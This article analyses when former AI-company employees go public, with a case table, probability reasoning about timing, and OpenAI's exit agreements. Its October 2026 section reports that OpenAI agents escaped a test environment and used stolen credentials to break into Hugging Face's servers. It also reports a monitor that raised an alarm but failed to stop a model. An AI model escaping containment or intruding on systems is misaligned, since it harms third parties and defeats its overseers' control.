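# When former employees of AI companies go public, and what observers read into the timing

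## What does the timing of a disclosure mean, and why do people argue about it?

People who leave AI companies sometimes tell the public what they saw there or what they came to fear. They post on social media, talk to reporters, write books or file public lawsuits. A public disclosure is a statement of this kind about a company by a current or former insider. Some former employees have spoken on the day they resigned, others after months of silence, and others shortly before their old company sold shares to the public or during a court case. The companies include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the chatbot Grok.

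People who argue about a disclosure often argue about its date too. Most readers cannot inspect a company's test results or internal messages, so they look for other signs of whether to believe the person speaking, and anyone can check the date. But people disagree about which period to count and what a long or short one shows.

### Who speaks, to whom, and about what

*A Word to the Wise* (2009), Miceli, Near and Dworkin's review of whistleblowing research, defines the term broadly, as a current or former employee disclosing illegal, immoral or illegitimate activity to someone who may be able to stop it. Laws usually define it more narrowly.

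The person who receives a disclosure may work inside the company. The European Union's whistleblower protection law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), distinguishes internal reporting (to people within the organisation), external reporting (to a public authority) and public disclosure (to everyone). "Regulatory reporting" would be a clearer name for the second category, because "external reporting" sounds as though it includes going to a newspaper, and it does not.

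Outsiders usually see only the public disclosure. A person who said nothing in public for a year may have spent that year writing to managers and then to a regulator. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, has published six case studies of named insiders at AI and technology companies, and in four of them the person went to the employer first. The sample is small, and AIWI did not ask the companies for their side. But the European directive also concludes, from empirical studies of workplaces in general, that most whistleblowers report internally.

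Disclosures also differ in what they assert. An allegation is a claim that a company did a specific thing, which evidence could confirm or refute. In June 2026, iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired* (2026) reported an engineer's allegation that xAI fired him after he raised safety concerns about Grok. Emails, dates and witnesses can help test that claim. A warning is a judgement about risk or direction that accuses nobody of a specific act. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reported that October that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. An email could not refute that argument, so readers have to weigh his reasons.

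Many statements fall in between. When the researcher Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). This sounds like an allegation because it describes something that had already happened, but he named no decision that an investigator could look up.

### Three ways to measure a delay

"Why did she wait so long?" has no answer until somebody says what the waiting began from. Three intervals matter:

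- **Delay after the event** is the time between learning of the conduct and speaking publicly.
- **Delay after departure** is the time between leaving the company and speaking publicly.
- **Time to deadline** is the time between the public disclosure and the next event it could affect, such as a share listing, a vote or a trial.

Ruth, a hypothetical engineer, learns on 3 March 2025 that her employer released a model without running a safety test it had promised to run. She tells her manager on 17 March, but nothing changes. She resigns on 30 January 2026, and a newspaper prints her account on 6 February. The company plans to list its shares on 20 February.

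| Interval | Starts | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay after the event | 3 March 2025 | 6 February 2026 | 340 days |
| Delay after departure | 30 January 2026 | 6 February 2026 | 7 days |
| Time to deadline | 6 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 14 days |

A critic can say that Ruth held the story back for eleven months and released it two weeks before the listing, while a friend can say that she went public within a week of leaving. Both have the dates right, but both leave out that she reported the matter internally on 17 March 2025, two weeks after she found out. If she had resigned on 1 April 2025 and every other date had stayed the same, she would have gone public about ten months after leaving, but her evidence would be no better or worse.

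Each interval has its own weakness as a measure. Measuring from departure makes anyone who resigns in order to speak look prompt. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about risk, according to Fortune, but a short gap after a departure like that doesn't show how long the person had held the view. Measuring from the event works for allegations, which concern a particular event, but works poorly for warnings, because a researcher who grows uneasy over two years has no single date to count from.

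How close a disclosure came to a deadline depends on which deadline the observer picks. A large AI company may have a product launch, a funding round, a lawsuit and a bill in the legislature all pending at once, so a determined critic can nearly always find something that a disclosure came "just before". The speaker also does not always choose the day, and in Ruth's case an editor may have chosen it.

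### Shares and contracts

Several of these dates matter because of how AI companies pay people and what they ask them to sign.

Companies often pay employees partly in promised shares, which become theirs on a schedule called vesting. Holloway's *Definition of vesting* explains that shares vest only while the employee works for the company, and that a schedule may begin with a "cliff", a minimum period before anything vests. A former Anthropic researcher said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the company's cliff was six months. Vesting gives an unhappy employee a reason to stay, and probably to stay quiet, until a vesting date.

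*Initial Public Offering (IPO)*, from the US securities regulator, the SEC, defines an IPO as the first time a company sells its shares to the public. The share listing in Ruth's story is an IPO. Bad news just before an IPO can lower the share price, and it can also reach investors while they can still decide not to buy.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of a company, even when the criticism is true and reveals no secret. A confidentiality agreement forbids revealing the company's non-public information, whether or not the person criticises anyone. The U.S. Congress' *Speak Out Act* (2022), which limits such terms only in disputes over sexual assault and harassment, defines the two similarly. Ruth would risk breaking a non-disparagement clause by saying "the managers there are careless", and a confidentiality agreement by describing the missing test, even in neutral words.

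### Late or prompt, somebody objects

People who distrust late disclosures tend to assume that anyone who learned of a real danger would have raised the alarm at once. To them, every month of silence makes the danger look less urgent and leaves time for other motives to develop, such as a job with a competitor, a quarrel over money or a lawsuit. If the person then speaks out when the company is most exposed, they seem to have picked the date to damage it. Lawmakers have shared some of this distrust. Miceli and colleagues found that no US state's whistleblower law named the media as a proper recipient of a report, and they thought the likely cause was that legislators suspected the motives of people who go to the press.

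The sympathetic reading is that an honest person has things to do before she speaks. She may need a lawyer to tell her what her contract forbids. She may want to check that she has understood the facts and give her employer a chance to put things right, which takes time even when everyone behaves well. The European Union, for example, allows an employer up to three months after acknowledging an internal report to give feedback on it. She may also be waiting for independent corroboration from another witness or from documents, because a company can dismiss an unsupported account more easily.

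The distrustful argument assumes that honest people speak at once, but the research gives little support to that. Miceli and colleagues report that most employees who believe they have seen wrongdoing do not act on it. Many stay silent because they think nobody can or will correct the problem, and they are often right. Observers should therefore expect most people who know something to stay silent, including those with a true story to tell. Any particular late speaker may still be opportunistic, but delay alone is weak evidence of that.

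People who speak out on the day they resign can still be accused of choosing their moment. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a post warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and he gave interviews the same day. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, found value in the post but called it "vague, with no proof, and no specific examples", a criticism that would apply whenever he had posted. She also quoted a reporter who said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle, since he had disclosed no wrongdoing by a particular company. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, describes an objection to the timing from the researcher Parker Thayer, who called the post the start of a well-funded publicity operation and found it suspiciously "fortuitous" that it came so close to the introduction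 of a radical AI bill.

### What a piece of evidence is worth

A little probability makes it easier to see what the two camps disagree about. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To update a belief, an observer multiplies the odds held before by the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer is undecided about Ruth's claim, so the odds that it is true are 1 to 1. The observer then learns something that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 2 to 1, a probability of two in three.

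How much a piece of evidence should change the odds on a claim depends only on the ratio of how often it turns up when such claims are true to how often it turns up when they are false. Evidence that turns up in 40% of true cases and 20% of false ones has a ratio of 2, and so does evidence that turns up in 4% and 2%. So even if hardly any honest person would wait a year, that doesn't show whether someone who waited is honest unless we also know how many dishonest people would wait that long. If an upcoming share listing is equally likely to prompt honest and dishonest people to speak, the ratio is 1, and the fact that Ruth spoke two weeks before the listing should not change the odds on her claim.

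The arithmetic also shows that it is inconsistent to count a late disclosure against one speaker and a prompt disclosure against another, as people commonly do. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of true claims and 60% of false ones come late. Lateness is then half as likely for a true claim as for a false one, so it moves an undecided observer to odds of 1 to 2 that the claim is true. The other 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones come promptly, so promptness is 1.75 times as likely for a true claim and must raise the observer's odds to 7 to 4. An observer can consistently find both very early and very late disclosures suspicious only if some timing in between counts in a claim's favour, and critics rarely say when that would be.

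### Is it true, is the speaker sincere, and why now?

Arguments about timing tend to confuse three questions: whether the claim is true, whether the speaker believes it, and why she spoke when she did. The timing may have a mundane explanation, such as a lawyer's advice or a newspaper's schedule. The truth of the claim depends on what the company did, not on the speaker's motives. An employee who resents his boss may hand over authentic test records, while a conscientious one may misread a log and wrongly accuse the company.

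Lawmakers have had to decide how far the motive and timing of a disclosure should affect legal protection. In 1986 a US appeals court refused to protect a federal employee's disclosures because his "primary motivation" was personal, according to a legal brief by the National Employment Lawyers Association. Under the current statute, as published on govinfo, the US government's site for official documents, a federal employee's disclosure does not lose protection because of the motive behind it or the time that has passed since the events. To be protected in the European Union, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, but her reasons for reporting it should be irrelevant.

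Those rules settle who deserves protection from retaliation, which is easier than deciding whom to believe. Miceli and colleagues advise managers who receive a complaint to focus on the alleged wrongdoing and not on the complainant. Managers can do that because they can check the records, but newspaper readers usually cannot. If Ruth produces the test log, her feelings about her old employer hardly matter. If the public has only her word that nobody ran the test, people have to judge the claim partly by her sincerity, and her reasons for speaking in February help them judge that.

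## When have former AI employees gone public?

The table below lists fourteen occasions between December 2020 and October 2026 when people who had left an AI company, or were about to, publicly criticised it or warned about AI. A group that spoke together counts as one case. The fifth column gives the date of the first public statement about the person's concerns. Where a statement mixed allegations with warnings, the table gives whichever made up most of it.

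| Who | Company | Left | Resigned or fired | First public statement | Channel | Main type | Nearest company event | Reason given for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Google | December 2020 | Disputed | December 2020 | Twitter | Allegation | Unknown | Her dismissal |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | April 2024 | Resigned | April 2024 | Online forum | Warning | Unknown | Unknown |
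| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | Resigned | 17 May 2024 | X | Warning | Launch of the GPT-4o model, 13 May | Unknown |
| Right to Warn signatories | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Various; some still employed | Various | 4 June 2024 | Open letter | Warning | Unknown | Unknown |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | October 2024 | Resigned | October 2024 | Substack | Warning | $6.6 billion funding round, just closed | To speak from outside the industry |
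| Suchir Balaji | OpenAI | August 2024 | Resigned | October 2024 | *The New York Times* | Allegation | $6.6 billion funding round, just closed | Unknown |
| Former X and xAI staff | X, xAI | Unknown | Unknown | 2 February 2026 | *The Washington Post*, anonymously | Allegation | French police raid, days later | Unknown |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | 9 February 2026 | Resigned | 9 February 2026 | X | Warning | Unknown | Unknown |
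| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | 9 February 2026 | Resigned | 11 February 2026 | Essay in *The New York Times* | Warning | First tests of advertising, 9 February | Start of advertising |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | OpenAI | March 2026 | Resigned | March 2026 | Social media | Warning | Pentagon deal, shortly before | Pentagon deal |
| Engineer who sued over Grok | xAI | Unknown | Fired, he alleges | June 2026 | Lawsuit | Allegation | SpaceX–xAI share listing | Unknown |
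| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | 8 September 2026 | Resigned | 8 September 2026 | Social media | Warning | Share listing, pending | Hack by OpenAI's agents |
| David Robinson | OpenAI | Between 10 September and 3 October 2026 | Resigned | 3 October 2026 | Essay in *The Atlantic* | Warning | Model launch shelved, same week | Unknown |
| Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang | OpenAI | By 1 October 2026 | Fired | 8 October 2026 | Open letter and X | Allegation | News of their dismissal, 1 October | Rumours about them among staff |

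### The earlier cases

The oldest case is that of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. She and her colleagues had written a paper about the risks of large language models, the systems that now run chatbots, and Google's managers wanted it withdrawn. Gebru posted on Twitter that Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. AIWI's *Case Studies* lists her complaint under the suppression of knowledge about AI risks and reports that she raised it inside Google before going public.

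Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He posted his thread on 17 May 2024, about a day after he stopped work, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). Measured from when he stopped work, he was one of the quickest people in the table to go public. But he also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over priorities for some time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. This reply supports Leike's credibility more than the timing does, because Altman had good reason to contest the criticism.

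Two OpenAI researchers spoke out in October 2024, and Fortune (2024) covered them together. Miles Brundage published a long post as he was leaving. He complained that OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could publish, and he hoped to be more persuasive from a nonprofit, because people often dismiss the industry's warnings about AI as hype. He had shown drafts to Altman and others, so the company had advance notice. Suchir Balaji had left in August after nearly four years, according to The Greek Courier (2025). About two months later he told *The New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, that the company had broken copyright law in training its models.

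### February and March 2026

People who leave technology companies usually post that they are grateful for the journey. *Why are AI leaders fleeing?* (2026), published in mid-February, contrasted these posts with a series of departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that read more like warnings from whistleblowers. Two of those departures happened on Monday, 9 February.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, posted the letter he had sent to colleagues on his last day there. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a whole series of connected crises. He added that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, within the company and in society at large. Only the remark about the company comes near an allegation. Sharma did not say which values Anthropic had set aside, or when, so the letter is poor evidence about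 the company, though it is good evidence of his state of mind.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models. She resigned on the day the company began testing advertisements inside ChatGPT, and that Wednesday she published her reasons in *The New York Times* (Edwards, *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*, 2026).

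Users have told ChatGPT things they tell few other people, creating what Hitzig called an "archive of human candor" (Tech Brew, 2026). OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and to keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers. Hitzig feared that OpenAI would soon break these promises, because a company that depends on advertising revenue gains strong reasons to override its own rules.

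Whether Hitzig waited only two days depends on when the count begins, because OpenAI had announced the advertisements before it tested them. Tangermann recalled in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that Altman had called advertising a "last resort" two years earlier. Hitzig could have objected publicly at the announcement, when OpenAI might still have dropped the plan. By February she was objecting to something the company was already doing. Nobody could check her forecast then, but people can later check whether advertisers have come to influence ChatGPT's answers.

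OpenAI was also in a dispute over a dismissal that week. KFGO, a US radio station, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had fired a top safety executive after she opposed its plans for AI erotica in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". She is not in the table because the newspaper broke the story and she was quoted responding to the company's allegation.

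A week earlier, on 2 February, *The Washington Post* had published accounts from more than half a dozen anonymous former employees of X and xAI. According to the summary in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, safety teams had "repeatedly warned management" that the companies' AI tools could produce sexual images of children. The safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025. Elon Musk was pressing staff to increase the time users spent on the product. Grok complied with about nine in ten requests to "undress" someone.

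The former employees supplied internal documents, so a reader can give the story some weight without knowing who they were or when they left, which could have been anywhere from a month to years before publication. AIWI lists a French police raid on xAI's offices, days after publication, among the story's results. But police seldom prepare a raid in a few days, so investigators had probably planned it before the story appeared.

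In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, announced on social media that she had stepped down on "principle". Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported that she resigned over how OpenAI had handled a newly announced partnership with the US Department of Defense. As with Hitzig, a public company decision explains both the resignation and its timing.

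### October 2026: David Robinson's essay

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Both October cases stem from this incident.

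*The Atlantic* published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" on Saturday 3 October. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped to draft its Preparedness Framework (its policy for handling dangerous capabilities) and overseen the safety reports for twelve model launches.

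Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching for problems, and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this method inherently produces occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more powerful. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a detailed Chinese summary of the essay, gives a second remedy besides the nuclear-style safeguards. Before AI companies build much stronger models, Robinson argued, they should work out how to make models choose safely when nobody is watching. He thought the pressure to do this would have to come from outside the companies.

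Most of this is a warning, but the essay also makes claims that can be checked. Robinson wrote that, to his knowledge, he had never met a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also wrote that in a second failure, after the Hugging Face hack, a monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop the model, and staff ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later. OpenAI's spokesperson answered in general terms that the company keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

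Robinson's leaving date is not public. According to 华尔街见闻, he was still advertising on X for an editor to work on safety transparency on 10 September, so he published the essay at most 23 days after leaving. It came out two days after news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety staff. Constantin noted that this was also the week the company shelved the launch of its Astra model because it had failed internal safety tests. Robinson had probably started the essay before the dismissals became news, since a magazine essay of that length usually takes more than two days to write, edit and check.

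Readers argued about his motives anyway. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, collected some reactions. One reader thought it the best essay of its kind so far, because Robinson treated safety as a practical subject with an existing literature. Another wanted a rule requiring anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how much they have cashed out.

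### October 2026: the three dismissals

*The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. That day, OpenAI told CBS News its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The company also spoke of a pattern of misconduct.

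Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, to audit the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. On 8 October the three published a four-page letter, and each posted their own account of events on X.

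Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without giving details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that he was told on his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied leaking any. Wang's stated offence was opening an executive's email. She answered that the company had given her access for recruiting work and that its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.

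In the letter, the three denied leaking concerns about monitoring the Astra model to the technology publication *The Information*, which had run a story on the subject on 1 September. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or narrowing its access, and they said that colleagues had become afraid to speak. They gave an unusually clear reason for writing that week, saying that "various versions of events" about them were circulating among OpenAI's staff.

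OpenAI maintained that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR, for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter and remained committed to outside evaluators. A research leader wrote "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" in an internal memo that the company shared with NPR.

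Neither side has produced evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three mishandled, and Korbak says nobody gave him anything in writing. According to 凤凰网, Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, said he did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal technical secrets, but that whether the punishment was justified depended on the kind of information involved.

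OpenAI's statement about the violations and Balesni's charge that the firing was "pretextual" could both be true. An employee can break a data-handling rule that managers normally overlook, and managers can then enforce it because they find the employee troublesome. Documents could show whether a violation took place, but showing a pretext would require knowing how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same thing.

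The week between the first news report and the letter is weak evidence of whether the three employees were sincere. The company had already accused them in public, and people tend to answer public accusations quickly whether or not they are guilty.

### How long did they wait?

We know at least roughly how long after leaving the speaker went public in eleven of the fourteen cases. In eight of them, the speaker went public before leaving or within about two weeks afterward: Gebru, Leike, Brundage, Sharma, Hitzig, Kalinowski, Coxon and the three dismissed OpenAI employees. Kokotajlo and Robinson took a few weeks at most. Balaji took about two months, and nobody took more than a year.

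| Main type | Within a month | About two months | More than a year | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Allegation | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All eight warnings with a known delay came within a month, compared with two of the three allegations. Warnings might plausibly come faster in general, because a person offering a judgement does not need to collect documents or find a second witness. But the difference in this table comes from Balaji's case alone. If the one slow case among the eleven had fallen at random, it would have been an allegation 27% of the time.

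Two of the five allegations are undated, so between two and four of the five came within a month. At least eight of the nine warnings did, which is a larger share even if four of the allegations did. But in that case the gap could be as small as 89% to 80%, and it would close if one more warning had taken longer than a month.

The two prompt allegations came from Gebru and the three OpenAI employees, who were disputing their own dismissals. They had no earlier period in which they knew about the event and kept quiet, which limits what their cases can show. Balaji's is the only dated allegation in the table about a company's conduct towards outsiders, and one case is too few for an average.

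The column of company events is evidence against the idea that most of these people were trying to speak before a deadline. Ten rows have a known event, and in seven of them the person spoke after it had happened. Hitzig, for example, spoke after a test had begun, and Kalinowski spoke after OpenAI had announced a deal. However, each row holds only one event, and somebody with a different theory could pick another.

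### Who is missing from the table

The table includes only people who went public. Nobody knows how many others left AI companies with similar concerns and said nothing, and without that number the table cannot show how long a worried employee usually waits. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people leave with a serious concern. Twelve speak under their own names within a month, eight speak anonymously years later, and 80 never speak. A table of named cases would list only the first twelve, and a reader might conclude that sincere people speak up at once, even though 88 of the 100 did not.

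Some departures show how little an outsider can infer from silence. In August 2024, Fortune asked Kokotajlo about a wave of resignations among OpenAI's safety researchers. He suspected that many of them shared his view that the company was unready for highly capable AI, but he could not speak for all of them. One person who left OpenAI in that period answered "no comment" when asked why. Tech Brew reported that two of xAI's co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, posted friendly farewells within a day of each other in February 2026. Meanwhile, unnamed current and former staff were telling reporters about internal disorder and workdays of twelve to sixteen hours. The co-founders may have had no complaints or may have kept them private.

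Anonymous sources are a large part of what is missing from the table. Of 30 anonymous cases that AIWI tracked between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 concerned AI safety, which is more than all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. How long these sources waited after leaving is unknown, because a leaving date could help a company identify them. AIWI's list includes a report that OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to match news stories to the employees who could have supplied them. The table can't show whether people who fear that kind of search wait longer than those who announce their resignation on X, or speak sooner because they expect to stay anonymous.

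The table's October 2026 end date also skews it toward short waits, because people who left recently appear only if they went public soon afterward. Eight of the fourteen cases are from 2026. Someone who left OpenAI in February 2026 and went public in the summer of 2027 would have waited more than a year, but would not be in the table.

Because the table counts only first statements, it leaves out some that people made long after leaving. Fortune reported that former OpenAI employees had backed an open letter and a court brief in 2025 against the company's plan to free itself from its nonprofit parent's control. Kokotajlo was among them, about a year after he left, but the table lists him as prompt because he had already spoken in April 2024. Others in the group may have been speaking for the first time, long after leaving, but a joint filing doesn't show how long each person had waited.

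Newspapers and researchers then select from the people who do speak. An editor has more reason to cover a senior person's resignation on the day it happens than a complaint from a junior engineer who left two years ago. AIWI found more than 70 whistleblowing cases and had published 22 by March 2026, choosing those that concerned AI safety or the leading AI companies. According to AIWI's summary of its six named cases, each had some effect on the company. A complaint that changed nothing and received no newspaper coverage was unlikely to be among them.

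## How do exit agreements delay or prevent criticism?

Some former employees who have not publicly criticised their company had signed agreements not to do so. Until May 2024, OpenAI routinely asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company and from disclosing that they had promised not to.

### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that worked much like shares. Because the company was private, holders couldn't sell the units on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranged for investors to buy them. In May 2024, the news site Vox obtained documents that set out what happened when somebody left.

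1. **On joining**, an employee signed paperwork requiring any leaver to sign a "general release" within 60 days of departure, or lose even vested units. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue over past disputes, so few people gave the line much thought.
2. **On leaving**, the employee received the release itself, which went much further. It contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a confidentiality clause and a ban on interfering with OpenAI's relationships with staff, suppliers and investors.
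3. **The deadline** could be far shorter than 60 days. In two cases that Vox examined, OpenAI gave the leaver seven days, and it resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer.
4. **Anyone who refused** heard that their vested units were at risk. When one leaver hired a lawyer and still would not sign, OpenAI changed the threat and told him that he would be ineligible for future tender offers. He would have owned units that he could not sell.

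OpenAI's exit agreement required former employees to keep its terms confidential "now and forever", according to excerpts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post co-written by the researcher Adam Scholl. The Vox reporter Kelsey Piper went further, writing in a passage reposted by the programmer Willison that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it.

Scholl and his co-authors counted more than 500 former employees who might have signed. A commenter who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 pointed out that he had owned no equity, and that the threat to take equity away applied only to people who left after 2019.

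Outsiders could therefore learn very little from this group's silence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of former employees with a serious criticism stay silent, as do 99% of those without one. The likelihood ratio of silence is then 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96, so silence barely changes the odds that a person has a serious criticism. Outsiders who did not know about the agreements could easily have read the same silence as approval.

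The clause silenced at most 500 people, and perhaps far fewer. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, wrote that some signatories might have felt quite constrained and others might never have noticed the clause. Another signatory, by then working at METR, had assumed that it did not cover reasonable or factual criticism, and later received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable.

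### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher whose job included forecasting how fast AI would progress. He resigned in April 2024. In an email to his team, he wrote that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", according to a *New York Times* report that the NZ Herald reprinted.

OpenAI sent him the usual paperwork. He and his wife thought hard about it and decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity. He told the company that he could not sign because he considered the policy unethical. He estimated that the vested units were worth roughly $1.7 million, while TIME put the figure at about $2 million.

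Kokotajlo's April posts on LessWrong gave his reasons for leaving OpenAI but didn't mention the exit agreement, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. He revealed that he had refused to sign it on 11 May, after the forum user simeon_c suggested that donors compensate him. Kokotajlo replied that the equity had probably made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He said he had wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI later, but added that "I'm not sure what I'd want to say yet" and that the prospect of media attention scared him a little.

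Events then moved quickly:

- **17 May:** Piper published her first report on the agreements. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, as she later recalled.
- **18 May:** Sam Altman apologised on X. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision.
- **By 22 May:** Vox had published company documents that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel units or block their sale. Altman had signed them in April 2023.
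- **23 May:** OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", according to NBC Los Angeles (2024). It also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.

Altman may have signed without reading the relevant pages, since chief executives sign many documents. But other senior managers had signed the exit letters, which stated the condition plainly, so it is hard to believe that nobody in charge knew.

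Kokotajlo never lost his units. He had 60 days from his departure, so even if he had left on 1 April, his deadline would have been 31 May, and OpenAI backed down before then. He still took a real risk, because he could not have known in April that OpenAI would back down.

He spoke at greater length on 4 June, the day he and twelve other current and former AI company employees published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. He wrote on X that OpenAI had never made the shift towards safety research he had hoped for. In the *New York Times*, he alleged that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI, and that some OpenAI staff believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft denied the allegation but later acknowledged that it had run such tests.

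Kokotajlo, the best-known person to refuse a non-disparagement clause, was not bound by one even before OpenAI backed down. He was still fairly quiet for several weeks between April and June. By his own account, he was unsure what to say and nervous about saying it. He also had good reason to be careful while $1.7 million depended on the company's decision. His case is a reason not to explain a former employee's silence entirely by a contract.

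### The release letters and the complaint to the SEC

The letters of 23 May left some former employees bound by their agreements. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. The company kept agreements in force where the promise not to disparage was mutual. Piper wrote that the people with mutual agreements included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the former OpenAI staff who lead Anthropic.

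In some letters OpenAI released the recipient from the non-disparagement clause. In others it wrote only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which left it room to change its mind. OpenAI released one recipient from the promise not to criticise, but apparently not from the promise to keep the agreement secret, so he did not think he could announce that he was free to criticise the company. He asked OpenAI for permission, and it agreed.

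Only five people had publicly confirmed their release when Scholl and his co-authors published their list. They suspected that OpenAI had left out some prominent people. Piper thought this unlikely, because about half a dozen former employees she had interviewed earlier had all since told her they were released, and she had not heard from anyone OpenAI had refused to release. Her evidence is better than a count of public announcements, since most people have little reason to announce their release.

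OpenAI still controlled who could sell. In at least two earlier tender offers, it capped sales at $2 million of units for former employees and $10 million for current ones, according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio. In June 2024, OpenAI told staff that current and former employees would take part equally from then on, according to a December article in Fortune (2024). It also gave up a claimed right to forcibly buy back units at "fair market value". These changes probably did as much for former employees' freedom as the letters, because a critic who cannot sell her shares still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

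On 1 July, lawyers for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair about a complaint they had recently filed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They argued that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had made no exception for reports to the SEC, as Whistleblower Network News explained. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities law violation to the agency.

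OpenAI had dropped the clauses by then, but the complaint still mattered for judging people who had kept quiet. Critics often ask why someone who spoke out late did not at least go to a regulator. A former OpenAI employee who read the agreement literally might have concluded that it also prohibited going to a regulator.

US Senator Grassley, who has long campaigned against such restrictions, wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024 that the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024). AIWI found no public record of SEC action on the complaint. The agency still enforces the rule, and fined the retailer Foot Locker over its separation agreements in May 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

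### Free to criticise, but not to give details

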